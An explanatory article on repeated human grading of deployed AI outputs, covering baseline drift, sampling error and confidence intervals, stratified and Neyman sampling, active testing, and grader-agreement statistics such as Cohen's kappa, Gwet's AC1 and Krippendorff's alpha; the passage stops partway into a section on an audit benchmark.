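# Repeated human evaluation of AI outputs and the stability of its baselines

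## What a repeated human evaluation measures

Organisations that run AI systems often have people grade a sample of the outputs at regular intervals, to learn whether quality has dropped. A shop may check its support chatbot every month, and a social network may check the model that labels posts that break its rules. Testing before release is not enough. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that most such tests take place in controlled settings that leave out the dynamics of real use.

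Repeated grading produces a series of scores, which the people in charge watch for changes. They investigate a drop and tend to credit a rise to the latest update. Both reactions assume that the measurement method stayed the same between scores.

### From one answer to a monthly score

Suppose an online shop's customer-support assistant answers tens of thousands of questions a month. People grade 300 of the answers each month, and in a typical month 90% pass.

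In March, a customer asks a shop's AI assistant how long the shop accepts returns on a kettle. The assistant replies that the customer has 30 days from delivery, and the shop logs the question and reply. At the end of the month, a script picks 300 answers at random from the log, including this one. A grader, meaning a person who scores outputs, checks the reply against the reference answer, a recorded answer that reads "30 days from delivery", and scores it using the rubric, the written criteria for scoring. Under this shop's rubric, an answer passes if it is factually correct and addresses what the customer asked. This reply does both, so the grader passes it. In total, 270 of the 300 answers pass, or 90%.

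That scheduled review, with its date and results, is called a round. When the shop compares April's round with March's, March's results are the baseline.

Ground truth is the answer that is actually correct for an item. It usually matches the reference answer, but not always. If the shop cut its return period to 14 days on 1 March and nobody updated the entry, the customer received a wrong answer, the grader passed it, and the 90% includes it. Strictly, the pass rate measures how often these graders, using this rubric and these reference answers, accept the assistant's answers.

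Many teams use the term "ground truth" more loosely. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) at the digital bank Nubank had three operations analysts label each test case and took the majority label as ground truth. This is a careful way to build a reference, but the analysts can still agree on a wrong label.

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a real review much like the shop's, which the company T-Tech runs for a support agent that answers questions about a referral programme. Graders train and pass an examination before they start. When T-Tech tested the new agent against its old rule-based bot, the graders scored random samples of conversations from both without knowing which system had handled each one. An error category counted if at least three of five graders chose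 it. T-Tech had also required critical errors to stay below 5% of the conversations under review.

### Benchmarks, customer ratings and automatic judges

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, which developers often run once per model to compare models. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026, a notice about statistical models for AI evaluation, distinguishes two quantities that such a test can estimate: benchmark accuracy, which is performance on those particular questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. The shop wants the second kind of figure. Its 300 answers represent everything the assistant told customers in March, and in April the script draws 300 new ones.

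Complaints and ratings come only from customers who choose to give them. One participant in NIST's workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys, or to answer them only when unhappy. At T-Tech, roughly one conversation in ten produced a rating. In T-Tech's test, graders found at least one error in 25.9% of the old bot's interactions and in 9.3% of the new agent's, but the average customer rating fell from 4.45 to 4.38, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Customers may have been rating something that the graders did not score, and they often can't tell that a fluent answer is wrong. Gupta and colleagues explain that a company can also raise its assistant's satisfaction score without improving its answers, by transferring hard cases and frustrated customers to human staff.

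An automatic judge, a language model that scores an AI system's outputs, can do at least as well as human graders. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) reports a trial in which a judge and human graders applied the same yes-or-no rubric to 522 cases. The judge came closer to an expert auditor's labels than the graders' majority vote did on almost every metric, and it worked about 15 times faster. Nubank's judges, after tuning, matched the analysts' majority label in 73% to 89% of held-out cases, depending on the criterion. Both teams used models that are now old, so current judges may well do better. But both teams used human labels as the standard of correctness, so they needed careful human grading to know how good their judges were.

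### What can move the score

In April the shop's score drops from 90% to 87%, or from 270 passes in March to 261. At least six different events could have caused the drop.

| What changed | How the shop loses nine passes | Did the assistant get worse? |
|---|---|---|
| The system | A new model version gets nine more questions about partial refunds wrong | Yes |
| The mix of inputs | Refund disputes grow from 20% to 32% of questions; the assistant still passes on 70% of disputes and 95% of everything else | Not on either kind of question |
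| Sampling luck | The random draw happens to pick up nine more bad answers than in March | No |
| The graders | Three graders score 100 answers each, and a strict newcomer passes 81 where a predecessor would have passed 90 | No |
| The rubric | A new rule requires a link to the returns form, and nine otherwise sound answers lack one | No |
| The reference answers | The shop cuts its return period to 14 days and the assistant answers accordingly, but nine correct answers fail against an entry that still reads 30 | No |

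All six produce the same 87%, so nobody can tell from the score alone which one happened. The right response depends on the cause, because the shop should repair the assistant in the first case and its own records in the last. If it changes the assistant to match an outdated entry, the answers will get worse.

The system can change even if the shop changes nothing, because a provider may alter a model it hosts. *GardenBench* (2026), a small daily test of language models, recorded scores that fluctuated from day to day.

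A change in the mix of inputs can lower the overall pass rate even when the assistant handles each kind of question as well as before. If it passes 95% of one kind and 70% of another, its overall pass rate is 90% when the split is 80/20 and 87% when the split is 68/32. For a manager who wants to know how customers fare, the fall is a real decline, because a larger share of them now receives a bad answer. But it isn't evidence for an engineer that the last update broke something.

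Baseline drift is a loss of comparability between a new result and its baseline that comes from the measurement rather than the system. It occurs when the graders, rubric or reference answers change. Drift can also hide a real decline. If a new model version produces nine fewer passes for the shop in the same month that a lenient grader adds nine, the score stays at 90%, so nobody investigates.

At Pinterest, a language model labels content that may break the platform's policies, and staff compare its labels with those that experts gave to a reference set. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) lists policy drift, content shift and model updates as the changes that periodic re-evaluation should detect. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes two checks that separate some of these changes. Staff test the model on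 the newest items in the reference set to see how well it handles new content. They also rerun the same model and prompt on the fixed version of the set that supplied the original baseline. If the score on the fixed version falls, new content can't be the cause, and a technical fault is more likely.

### How much of a change luck can explain

Of the six causes, sampling luck is the one whose usual size a team can calculate from a single round. *evalci* (2026), a paper about a statistics library for comparing language models, describes an evaluation result as "a noisy estimate of an underlying population quantity". For the shop, that quantity is the pass rate it would find if graders scored every answer of the month. Suppose the true rate is exactly 90%. One random sample of 300 might contain 273 passes and another 266, though nothing about the assistant differs between them. The standard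 error is the typical size of that scatter. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for scores that are either pass or fail, where *p* is the pass rate and *n* the number of graded answers:

standard error = √( *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n* )

With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 300 this is √(0.09 / 300), or about 0.017. The standard error is therefore 1.7 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. For March, that is about 3.4 points, so the interval runs from 86.6% to 93.4%. If the shop repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95 in every 100 such intervals would contain the true rate. Other formulas work better for small samples or very high pass rates. April's 87% lies inside March's interval. If the true rate were 90% in both months, roughly one sample in twenty would contain 261 passes or fewer. The change from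 March to April is less certain than either score because both samples contribute sampling error.

Larger samples reduce the standard error, but the shop must grade four times as many answers to halve it. Grading 1,200 a month would reduce the margin from 3.4 points to 1.7.

The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. Suppose the 300 answers came from 100 conversations, three from each, and the answers within a conversation always passed or failed together. The shop would then have only 100 separate pieces of evidence, and the true margin would be 5.9 points. Miller found a similar effect in a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions about each passage. Accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

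The confidence interval covers only sampling error. A stricter new grader shifts the score but leaves the interval's width almost unchanged, and grading more answers won't reveal the shift. In T-Tech's figures after launch, for example, graders recorded errors in 1,644 of 13,615 consultations, or 12.07%, compared with 9.3% in the earlier test. The later figure has a standard error below 0.3 points. The earlier one comes from a sample of 747 interactions split between the two systems. If the split was even, the 95% interval around 9.3% runs from about 6.4% to 12.2%, so sampling error in the smaller sample could account for nearly the whole gap.

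Customers' average rating was also lower after launch, at about 4.1 compared with 4.38 in the test. Both drops could have come from a harder mix of questions, so together they don't establish a decline. Stoianov and colleagues call the comparison descriptive because the traffic and the samples may have differed between the two periods. That seems right, and the very large second sample doesn't correct for such differences.

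### What practitioners report missing

Rao and colleagues studied the obstacles to monitoring AI systems after release. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025. Two were by invitation, one for 33 federal agency staff and one for 26 outside experts, and the third drew 157 people. The team also reviewed 87 papers, and two of its members sorted participants' statements into themes. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the report's quotations come from notes and are only nearly verbatim. The report records practitioners' views and contains no measured rates, so readers cannot use it to determine what share of organisations has a given problem.

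Two of the problems directly affect the shop's monthly score. The first is a lack of high-quality ground-truth data for checking outputs after release. One paper in the review describes correct labels for live systems as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". The shop can check answers easily because its returns policy is written down. For an assistant that gives advice, the correct answer may emerge months later or never.

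Repeated human evaluation also lacks baselines and thresholds. Participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines. They also wanted "deviation thresholds", meaning agreed distances from the baseline that would trigger a review or a correction. They had not settled how long to wait between rounds or how to balance human and automated checks.

T-Tech's limit on critical errors is fixed at 5%. After the test, graders found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 conversation segments (95% interval 0.3% to 1.6%), so the agent passed easily. It would still pass if that rate tripled by the next round, although a deviation threshold is meant to catch such a rise.

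## Choosing which outputs to review

Before drawing a sample, a team should define the population, the full set of outputs that the failure rate will describe. For the shop, this is every answer the assistant gave to customers in one calendar month. The team also needs to decide whether to include cases such as test messages from staff or conversations that a human employee took over halfway. If a privacy policy lets graders read only the conversations of customers who agreed to share them, the score describes only the answers those customers received, and other customers may be getting better or worse answers.

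### Answers, conversations and agent tasks

The team also has to choose the unit that a grader passes or fails. It can be a single answer, a whole conversation, or a complete task by an agent, a system that takes actions such as cancelling an order. If 4% of answers fail, failures are independent, and every conversation contains five answers, then 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%, of conversations contain at least one failed answer. A team that switches from answers to conversations between rounds will therefore see the failure rate jump even if the assistant hasn't changed.

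Graders can rarely judge an agent by its final message alone. *AI Evals*, a practitioners' guide that grew out of a course for engineers and product managers, gives the example of an agent that cancels orders. The grader has to see whether the agent picked the right order and waited for the cancellation to go through before announcing it. The guide therefore uses traces, which are full records from the user's first query to the final response, including the documents the system retrieved and the tools it used. Software vendors define the term differently, so a team should write down its own definition.

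On social networks, the unit can be a view. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Yang and Farooq, 2026), a paper from Pinterest, defines prevalence as the fraction of a day's views that went to content violating a given policy. A violating post therefore counts once for each view it received that day.

Mixing units causes trouble. If a script picks a conversation at random and then one answer from it, an answer in a ten-answer conversation has a tenth of the chance of an answer that stands alone. Long conversations are often the ones that went wrong, so this shortcut tends to flatter the assistant. Grading every answer in the chosen conversations avoids the problem, but the grades are then no longer independent. Miller corrects the standard error for such grouping as follows:

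clustered standard error = √( SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*) )

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different answers from the same conversation. If answers within a conversation are unrelated, the sum is close to zero and the ordinary formula holds.

### Why complaints can't give a failure rate

A bank's assistant might give 30,000 answers a month, 27,000 of them routine and 3,000 hard. If 2% of the routine answers and 20% of the hard ones fail, there are 540 + 600 = 1,140 failures, a true failure rate of 3.8%.

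Customers complain about 200 answers, and graders confirm that 120 of those were wrong. The bank can fix those 120 faults, but it still doesn't know its failure rate. Dividing the 120 by the number of complaints gives 60%. Dividing by the number of all answers gives 0.4%, which leaves out the 1,020 wrong answers that nobody complained about. Changes in the number of complaints are just as unreliable, since a more prominent complaint button could double the count in a month when the assistant didn't change.

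Automatic flags have similar gaps. *AI Evals* warns that a classifier trained to spot failures favours the kinds it was trained on, and that an extreme value, such as a very slow response, may be unrelated to quality. The guide advises keeping some random traces in every batch so the team might find failures that no current signal covers.

The requirement is stricter for estimating a rate, because every output in the population must have some chance of selection and the team must know that chance. The bank can still use flags. For example, it can put flagged answers in a separate group, review a large share of them, and draw a smaller random share from everything else.

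### Three ways to spend 300 reviews

Under simple random sampling, every answer has the same chance of selection. With a true rate of 3.8% and 300 reviews, the standard error is √(0.038 × 0.962 / 300), or 1.10 percentage points. (Because the sample comes from a finite log, the exact variance is smaller by a factor of 1 − 300/30,000, which is too little to matter here.)

Part of that error comes from the number of hard questions in the draw. The script will pick 30 on average, but anything from 20 to 40 is ordinary. Proportional stratified sampling removes this source of luck. The bank sorts the log into strata, which are groups that it samples separately, and gives each stratum the same share of the reviews as it has of the traffic: 270 routine answers and 30 hard ones. For a stratum *h* with traffic share *W*ₕ, failure rate *p*ₕ and *n*ₕ reviews:

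estimated failure rate = Σ *W*ₕ × (failure rate found in stratum *h*)

standard error = √( Σ *W*ₕ² × *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) / *n*ₕ )

The result is 1.06 points. The improvement is small because the gap between routine and hard questions accounts for only about 8% of the variance. The rest is variation among answers within each group, which proportional quotas do not reduce.

Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives more reviews to a stratum that is large or whose results vary a lot:

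*n*ₕ = *n* × *W*ₕσₕ / Σ *W*ⱼσⱼ, where σₕ = √( *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) )

For routine answers σ is 0.14, and for hard ones it is 0.40. Multiplying by the traffic shares gives 0.126 and 0.040, so the hard stratum gets 0.040/0.166 of the reviews, or 72, and the routine stratum gets the other 228. The standard error falls to 0.96 points. Simple random sampling would need about 400 reviews to reach the same standard error.

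| Design | Routine reviews | Hard reviews | Failures graders can expect to find | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 270 | about 30 | 11 | 1.10 |
| Proportional | 270 | 30 | 11 | 1.06 |
| Neyman | 228 | 72 | 19 | 0.96 |
| Even split, with weights | 150 | 150 | 33 | 1.08 |

With an even split, the bank needs to weight each group's failure rate by that group's share of all outputs. In 150 routine and 150 hard reviews, graders can expect 3 + 30 = 33 failures, and dividing 33 by 300 gives 11%, nearly three times the true rate. Neyman quotas cause a smaller error of the same kind, with a raw average of about 6.3%. If the bank changed its quotas between rounds and kept plotting raw averages, the plotted failure rate would change even if the assistant's performance had not.

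Inverse-probability weighting removes the bias. Each reviewed answer counts for as many answers as it represents, which is one divided by its chance of selection, πᵢ. With *z*ᵢ equal to 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and *N* answers in the population, this gives the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

estimated failure rate = (1/*N*) × Σ *z*ᵢ/πᵢ

Each routine answer had a 150/27,000 chance of being chosen for review, so each one reviewed represents 180 answers. Each hard answer had a 150/3,000 chance, so each one reviewed represents 20. The estimate is (3 × 180 + 30 × 20) / 30,000 = 3.8%.

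When weighted, the even split has an overall standard error between those of the simple random and proportional samples. It also estimates the failure rate on hard questions far more precisely, with a standard error of 3.3 points, compared with 7.3 from only 30 reviews. A bank concerned mostly with hard questions could sensibly choose it.

Strata also make a change in the score easier to interpret. In the case where the shop's score fell to 87% only because refund disputes became more common, weighting April's results by March's traffic gives 90%, which shows that the assistant's performance had not changed. To do this, the shop needs to count each stratum's traffic every month.

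### When the quotas rest on a bad guess

Neyman's formula requires each stratum's failure rate, which the reviews are meant to estimate. If the bank believes that routine answers almost never fail and uses 270 of its 300 reviews on the hard ones, the weighted estimate is still unbiased, but its standard error rises to 2.3 points, twice that of a simple random sample. In more than half of such rounds, the 30 reviews of routine answers would find no failures, and the bank would report a rate near 2%.

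Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, ran into this problem in tests on image classifiers. They restate the standard theorem that Neyman allocation with correct variances is at least as precise as proportional allocation, which in turn is at least as precise as simple random sampling. They grouped the images into ten strata by how likely the classifier was predicted to be right on each one. The reduction in labels needed ranged from none on one dataset to about tenfold on another. With estimated variances, however, Neyman allocation sometimes did worse than simple random sampling. On one dataset it gave too few labels to images on which the classifier was confident, even though results on those images varied considerably. They recommend proportional allocation by default.

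A monthly programme has an advantage over a one-off test because earlier rounds supply failure rates for the formula. However, those rates were measured on the old assistant. If an update breaks routine answers, the new failures will be in a stratum that gets few reviews per answer under an allocation based on last month's rates. Setting a minimum number of reviews for every stratum limits the harm.

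### When graders find no failures

Suppose the bank cares about one severe fault, such as the assistant revealing another customer's balance, and 300 random reviews turn up none. The usual formula gives a standard error of √(0 × 1 / 300) = 0, which would imply certainty. A better approach asks how high the true rate could be while still leaving a 5% chance of seeing nothing:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.99%

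For large samples, this is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. After a clean round of 300, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%, or roughly 300 exposed balances a month. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean reviews. If the true rate were 0.1%, a round of 300 would have only a 26% chance of including even one case.

Social networks also have to measure rare failures. The method page for Meta's *prevalence metric* gives an example in which 18 to 20 of every 10,000 views are of content that breaks Meta's nudity rules. Getting a range that narrow with simple random sampling would take around 730,000 reviews. For rarer violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit, with 95% confidence that the true figure is below it. Meta also notes that its labelers make mistakes in both directions. When failures are rare, wrongly failing good answers distorts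 the measured rate most. If the true failure rate is 0.1% and graders wrongly fail one good answer in 500, the measured rate is about 0.3%.

Aiming reviews at risky outputs helps to find failures. Yang and Farooq draw a daily sample from Pinterest's stream of views, using a machine-learning model to favour content that is risky or widely seen, and correct for the unequal chances of selection so that the estimate stays unbiased. An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. Suppose 30 of the bank's 30,000 answers in a month reveal a balance, and a filter flags 600 answers, including 24 of the 30. Reviewing 150 of the flagged answers should find about six cases, which is plenty to study. But if 150 reviews of the other 29,400 answers find no failures, the failure rate among them could still be as high as about 2%. The upper limit for the whole month is then higher than it would be after 300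 random reviews that found no failures, because only reviews outside the filter can find what it missed.

### Active testing

Active testing selects individual items for review, whereas stratified sampling works with groups. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) uses a second model, called the surrogate, to estimate how badly the tested model is likely to do on each unlabelled item. The next item is drawn at random, with likely failures given a higher chance of selection. Someone labels it, the surrogate may learn from the new label, and the cycle repeats until the budget of *M* labels runs out.

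Averaging those results directly would overstate the error, because the chosen items are harder than average. Each result therefore needs a weight. For the *m*-th label from a pool of *N* items, where *q* was the chance of drawing that item at that step:

weight = 1 + (*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*) × ( 1/((*N* − *m* + 1) × *q*) − 1 )

If all the remaining items are equally likely to be selected, *q* is 1/(*N* − *m* + 1) and the weight is 1. Items with a higher chance of selection get a weight below 1, and those with a lower chance get a weight above 1. Kossen and colleagues also gave every item a minimum chance of selection, because an item with a tiny chance would otherwise get a very large weight.

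On two simpler image datasets, the method needed about a quarter as many labels as random selection for the same precision, and on the harder CIFAR-100 it needed about half as many. The results depended on the surrogate, and when one network's own uncertainty guided the choice, the estimates were worse than with random selection. A network's uncertainty is by definition low on its confident mistakes, so a different model is needed to identify them.

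In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) made the procedure practical for language models by using a surrogate that learned from a few examples in its prompt, needed no retraining, and could be much smaller than the model under test. Across four text-classification tasks, estimation error was typically 25% to 50% lower than with random selection, with a median reduction of 32%. One combination did badly, which the team traced to a large number of incorrect labels in the dataset. Plausibly, a wrong label on an easy item makes a correct answer look like a confident mistake, and the item's low chance of selection then magnifies the effect on the estimate. The team's approximate 95% intervals also contained the true estimation error only 88% of the time.

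Choosing outputs to review is harder when a model writes out its answers, as a support assistant does, than when it picks a label. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, tried two adaptations of the weighted method on generated text, and neither beat random selection. They attribute this to the weights, because a question that is easy for the surrogate but hard for the tested model is unlikely to be selected, yet dominates the estimate when it is. Their own method returns to strata. The surrogate answers every question ten times, the questions are sorted into five strata by how much those answers differ in meaning, and an approximate Neyman rule sets how many questions to label from each stratum. This method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random selection, or 22.9% fewer on average. All the tests used questions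 whose final answer a program could extract and check, so the reduction may not carry over to open-ended advice.

In July, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) returned to the weighted method in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* and added automatic predictions to the estimate itself. Their intervals reached the intended coverage with substantially fewer labels, on tabular data and images. The savings reported since 2021 have fallen from between half and three quarters of the labels in tests on images to about a quarter in later tests on written answers, although the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison.

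### A simple design that is hard to beat

Most of those gains are measured against plain random selection. In October, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) set a harder baseline in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They took datasets that people had already fully labelled, hid the labels, let each method request a limited number of them, and compared its estimate with the full human average. Their reference method sorts outputs into ten strata by an automatic judge's score, samples the strata proportionally, and combines the human grades with the usual weights. The judge's scores affect which outputs people grade but are not included in the average.

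The stratified mean already beat random selection comfortably. For one of the 19 question-answering systems in the study, random selection had nearly three times the mean squared error. At 250 labels per system, an active method called RobustASI beat random selection within its own procedure for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat the stratified mean for only four. A related method with a hard cap on the number of labels beat the stratified mean for seven. RobustASI limits the number of labels only on average, and it exceeded its budget in about 48% of runs.

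Unequal quotas based on the judge's confidence reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems, but the effect ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the judge rated the answers in its top stratum as almost certainly good, so the rule cut that stratum from 25 labels to five, even though people had accepted only 77% of those answers.

Some designs can do better than the stratified mean. In a two-stage set-up, fixed quotas based on the judge's scores beat the proportional mean for 17 of the 19 systems. In the same set-up, an adaptive design spent part of its budget on a pilot and moved the quotas halfway towards those indicated by the pilot. It improved on the fixed quotas, also for 17 systems, but its ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value in only 88% to 94% of repetitions. This is a serious drawback for a monthly programme, because the team uses the interval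 to decide whether a drop deserves attention.

The two Liu papers are compatible on unequal quotas, although they seem to disagree. The May method adds a constant to its estimate of each stratum's variability, so that no stratum is sampled at more than about 1.7 times the rate of another. In the October study, making the judge's probabilities less extreme reduced the error in 20 of 27 configurations, and making them more extreme increased it in 26. Mild departures from proportional quotas look reasonable, but large ones need good evidence about where failures vary.

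For most teams that grade a few hundred outputs a month, proportional stratified sampling is the sensible place to start. It needs no pilot, and graders can get the whole batch at once, whereas active testing in its original form uses earlier grades to choose each next item. Liu, Zou and colleagues suggest five to ten strata, and fewer when the budget is small. With 100 labels on a dataset with four task groups, five strata per group gave a smaller error than ten, which left 30 of the 40 strata with only two labels each.

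### Fresh samples or the same questions again

So far each round has drawn new outputs. A team can instead store one set of inputs and have every new version of the assistant answer them again. If σ² is the variance of a single score, *n* the number of reviews in each round, and ρ the correlation between the two scores on the same input, then:

variance of the difference = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/*n*

Two fresh samples contain different questions, so ρ is zero. On a stored set it is usually positive, because a question that defeats one version often defeats the next. Suppose the old version fails 12 of 300 stored questions, the new one fails 15, and ten of the failures are the same. Five answers got worse and two got better, and the other 293 cancel out. The failure rate rose by one point with a standard error of about 0.9, compared with 1.7 for two separate samples with the same results. One point is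 still within the reach of chance, but graders can now read the five new failures side by side with the old answers. (How many reviews a team needs to detect a given change is a matter for a later section.)

An unchanged assistant may score differently each time it is tested, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Prediction noise affects any claim based on the scores, while data noise matters only when the claim extends beyond the stored questions to customers' questions in general. Rerunning the same set does not reduce data noise. Comparing two versions question by question cancels much of it, and in some cases can reveal differences several times smaller than could otherwise be detected.

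Collecting several answers to each question also reduces prediction noise. In Miller's example, where difficulty is evenly spread, a second answer per question cuts the variance of a score by a third, and four answers cut it by half. This is well worth doing when a program grades the answers. But people need as much time to grade a second answer as to grade an answer to a new question, and a new question reduces both kinds of noise, so their time is better spent on new questions when the goal is to estimate an overall failure rate.

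A stored set of questions becomes outdated. If the bank launches a credit card in May, a set from January contains no questions about it, so the score can hold steady while customers get bad advice. Developers also fix the failures they see, so the assistant may improve more on the stored questions than on other questions. *AI Evals* recommends running a test less often, or retiring it, once the assistant consistently passes everything in it, and accepts that scores may stop being comparable as the set changes. Conversations are hard to replay because the customer's second message was a reply to the old version's first answer. Replaying agent tasks requires restoring accounts and orders to their earlier state.

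Fresh samples reflect current traffic, but they can miss a small decline, and they don't separate changes in the questions from changes in the assistant. The guide suggests reviewing at least 100 fresh traces in each cycle, typically every two to four weeks. A sample of 100 works well for discovering new kinds of failure, which is the guide's purpose, but it gives an imprecise estimate of the failure rate. At the bank's rate of 3.8%, the 95% margin of error on 100 random reviews is about 3.7 points, almost as large as the rate.

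Pinterest meets both needs by checking the newest items and a fixed version of its reference set. Alternatively, a team that can still run the old version of its AI system can have it answer this month's questions too. The comparison is then paired and the questions are current, but the team has to grade 600 answers instead of 300.

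## Agreement between graders

Two people can apply the same rubric to the same answer and disagree about whether it passes. The formulas for sampling error don't account for this because they treat every grade as correct. A team can find out how often graders disagree only by having two people independently grade some of the same outputs.

Percent agreement is the share of outputs to which two graders gave the same score. Suppose two graders score the same 100 answers. They both pass 90, both fail 2 and split on the other 8, so they agree on 92%. This is weak evidence that they graded carefully, because when nearly every answer passes, two people who barely read them would also agree most of the time.

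Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this. It suits two graders who sort the same outputs into categories such as pass and fail:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement. *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if each grader kept their overall pass rate but assigned passes and fails at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

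### Why 92% agreement can give a kappa of 0.29 or 0.84

Suppose the eight splits divide evenly, so that each grader passes 94 answers and fails 6. By chance, they would both pass 0.94 × 0.94 of the answers and both fail 0.06 × 0.06, which makes *P*ₑ 0.887. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29.

Now suppose they grade a much harder batch, where both pass 46 answers, both fail 46, and they disagree on eight, with each grader passing four of the eight. They still agree on 92%, but each grader passes only half the answers, so *P*ₑ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.42 / 0.5 = 0.84. In the easy batch, chance alone would produce 88.7% agreement, so the eight disagreements take up most of the remaining 11.3 points. In the hard batch, they take up only eight of the remaining 50.

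Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. The low figure still matters to a team that grades outputs to find failures. Of the ten answers in the easy batch that at least one grader failed, the graders agreed on only two.

Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, show the same effect in veterinary data. Two examiners looked at dogs' eyes to decide whether the dogs were fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes (88%), but kappa was 0.18. Kappa rose to 0.77 when the team rearranged the data to split the joint decisions evenly between "yes" and "no" while keeping the seven disagreements. They recommend reporting agreement separately for each category. Agreement on "no" is twice the number of joint "no" decisions, divided by that doubled number plus the number of disagreements. For these examiners,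 agreement was 94% on "yes" and only 22% on "no".

Gwet's AC1, a statistic that the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed as an alternative, keeps kappa's formula but estimates chance agreement differently. *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, a paper on the paradox, gives the definition, where *K* is the number of categories and π the average share of grades in each:

*P*ₑ = (1/(*K* − 1)) × Σ π(1 − π)

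In the easy batch this is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113, so AC1 is 0.91. Unlike kappa, it rises when one category dominates. This avoids the paradox but creates a different problem, which appears if each grader fails six answers completely at random:

| | 90 joint passes, 2 joint fails | 46 joint passes, 46 joint fails | Each grader fails 6 at random (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% | 89% |
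| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Agreement on passes | 96% | 92% | 94% |
| Agreement on fails | 33% | 92% | 6% |

An AC1 of 0.87 is hard to accept as evidence of good grading when the graders have no idea which answers are bad. Teams do best to report the four counts themselves, with agreement on fails beside whichever coefficient they prefer.

All these figures are also imprecise when fails are rare. If one of the eight splits had been a joint fail, kappa would have been 0.42 instead of 0.29. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which compares people with language models as labellers of text, warns of the same problem in samples of 100. In four of its studies, fewer than 14% of labels were positive, and raw agreement exceeded 85% while a chance-corrected coefficient stayed below 0.45.

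High agreement with a low kappa is common in evaluations of AI systems. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked a language model's annotations of 25 records of AI agents at work. They agreed 92.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.067. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, reports a kappa of exactly zero for some tasks. Kappa is zero whenever one grader passes everything, because observed and expected agreement then both equal the other grader's pass rate.

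### More graders, missing grades and ordered scores

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more graders. For an output with *r* grades, of which *n*ⱼ are in category *j*, agreement is the share of pairs of graders who match:

*P*ᵢ = Σ *n*ⱼ(*n*ⱼ − 1) / (*r*(*r* − 1))

If an output gets two passes and a fail, one of the three pairs of grades matches, so *P*ᵢ is 1/3. The average of *P*ᵢ over all outputs replaces *P*ₒ in kappa's formula, and *P*ₑ is the sum of the squares of each category's overall share of the grades. Every output needs the same number of grades, but different people can give them. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains that the paradox affects this whole family of coefficients, so adding graders does not remove it.

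Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of graders and with gaps, for instance when two people graded some answers and three graded others. An output with a single grade contributes nothing, because there is no second grade to compare it with. Alpha counts disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between grades of the same output, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between grades paired at random from the whole set. For pass or fail, a mismatch counts as 1 and a match as 0. On an ordered scale, larger gaps can count for more. Suppose one grader gives four answers the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 1, 2, 4 and 4. If the scores are treated as unordered labels, alpha is 0.70. If disagreement is the squared difference between scores, which assumes equal steps on the scale, alpha is 0.93 because the only mismatch is a single step.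 Weighted kappa gives similar partial credit but compares only two graders.

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing among these statistics, recommends reporting a confidence interval with each. It also describes alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two graders give pass-or-fail scores and no scores are missing. But alpha in that case is closer to Scott's pi, an older coefficient that uses the graders' pooled pass rate. Kappa and pi differ when one grader passes more answers than the other.

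### An audit in which almost every verdict was the same

Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, had to interpret kappa in an extreme case. They built a benchmark from 1,918 records of simulated household tasks. Each record contained a deliberate fault, such as a moved object or a newly locked fridge, and a label identifying the fault. The team calls these faults drift, meaning that a system departs from its intended behaviour.

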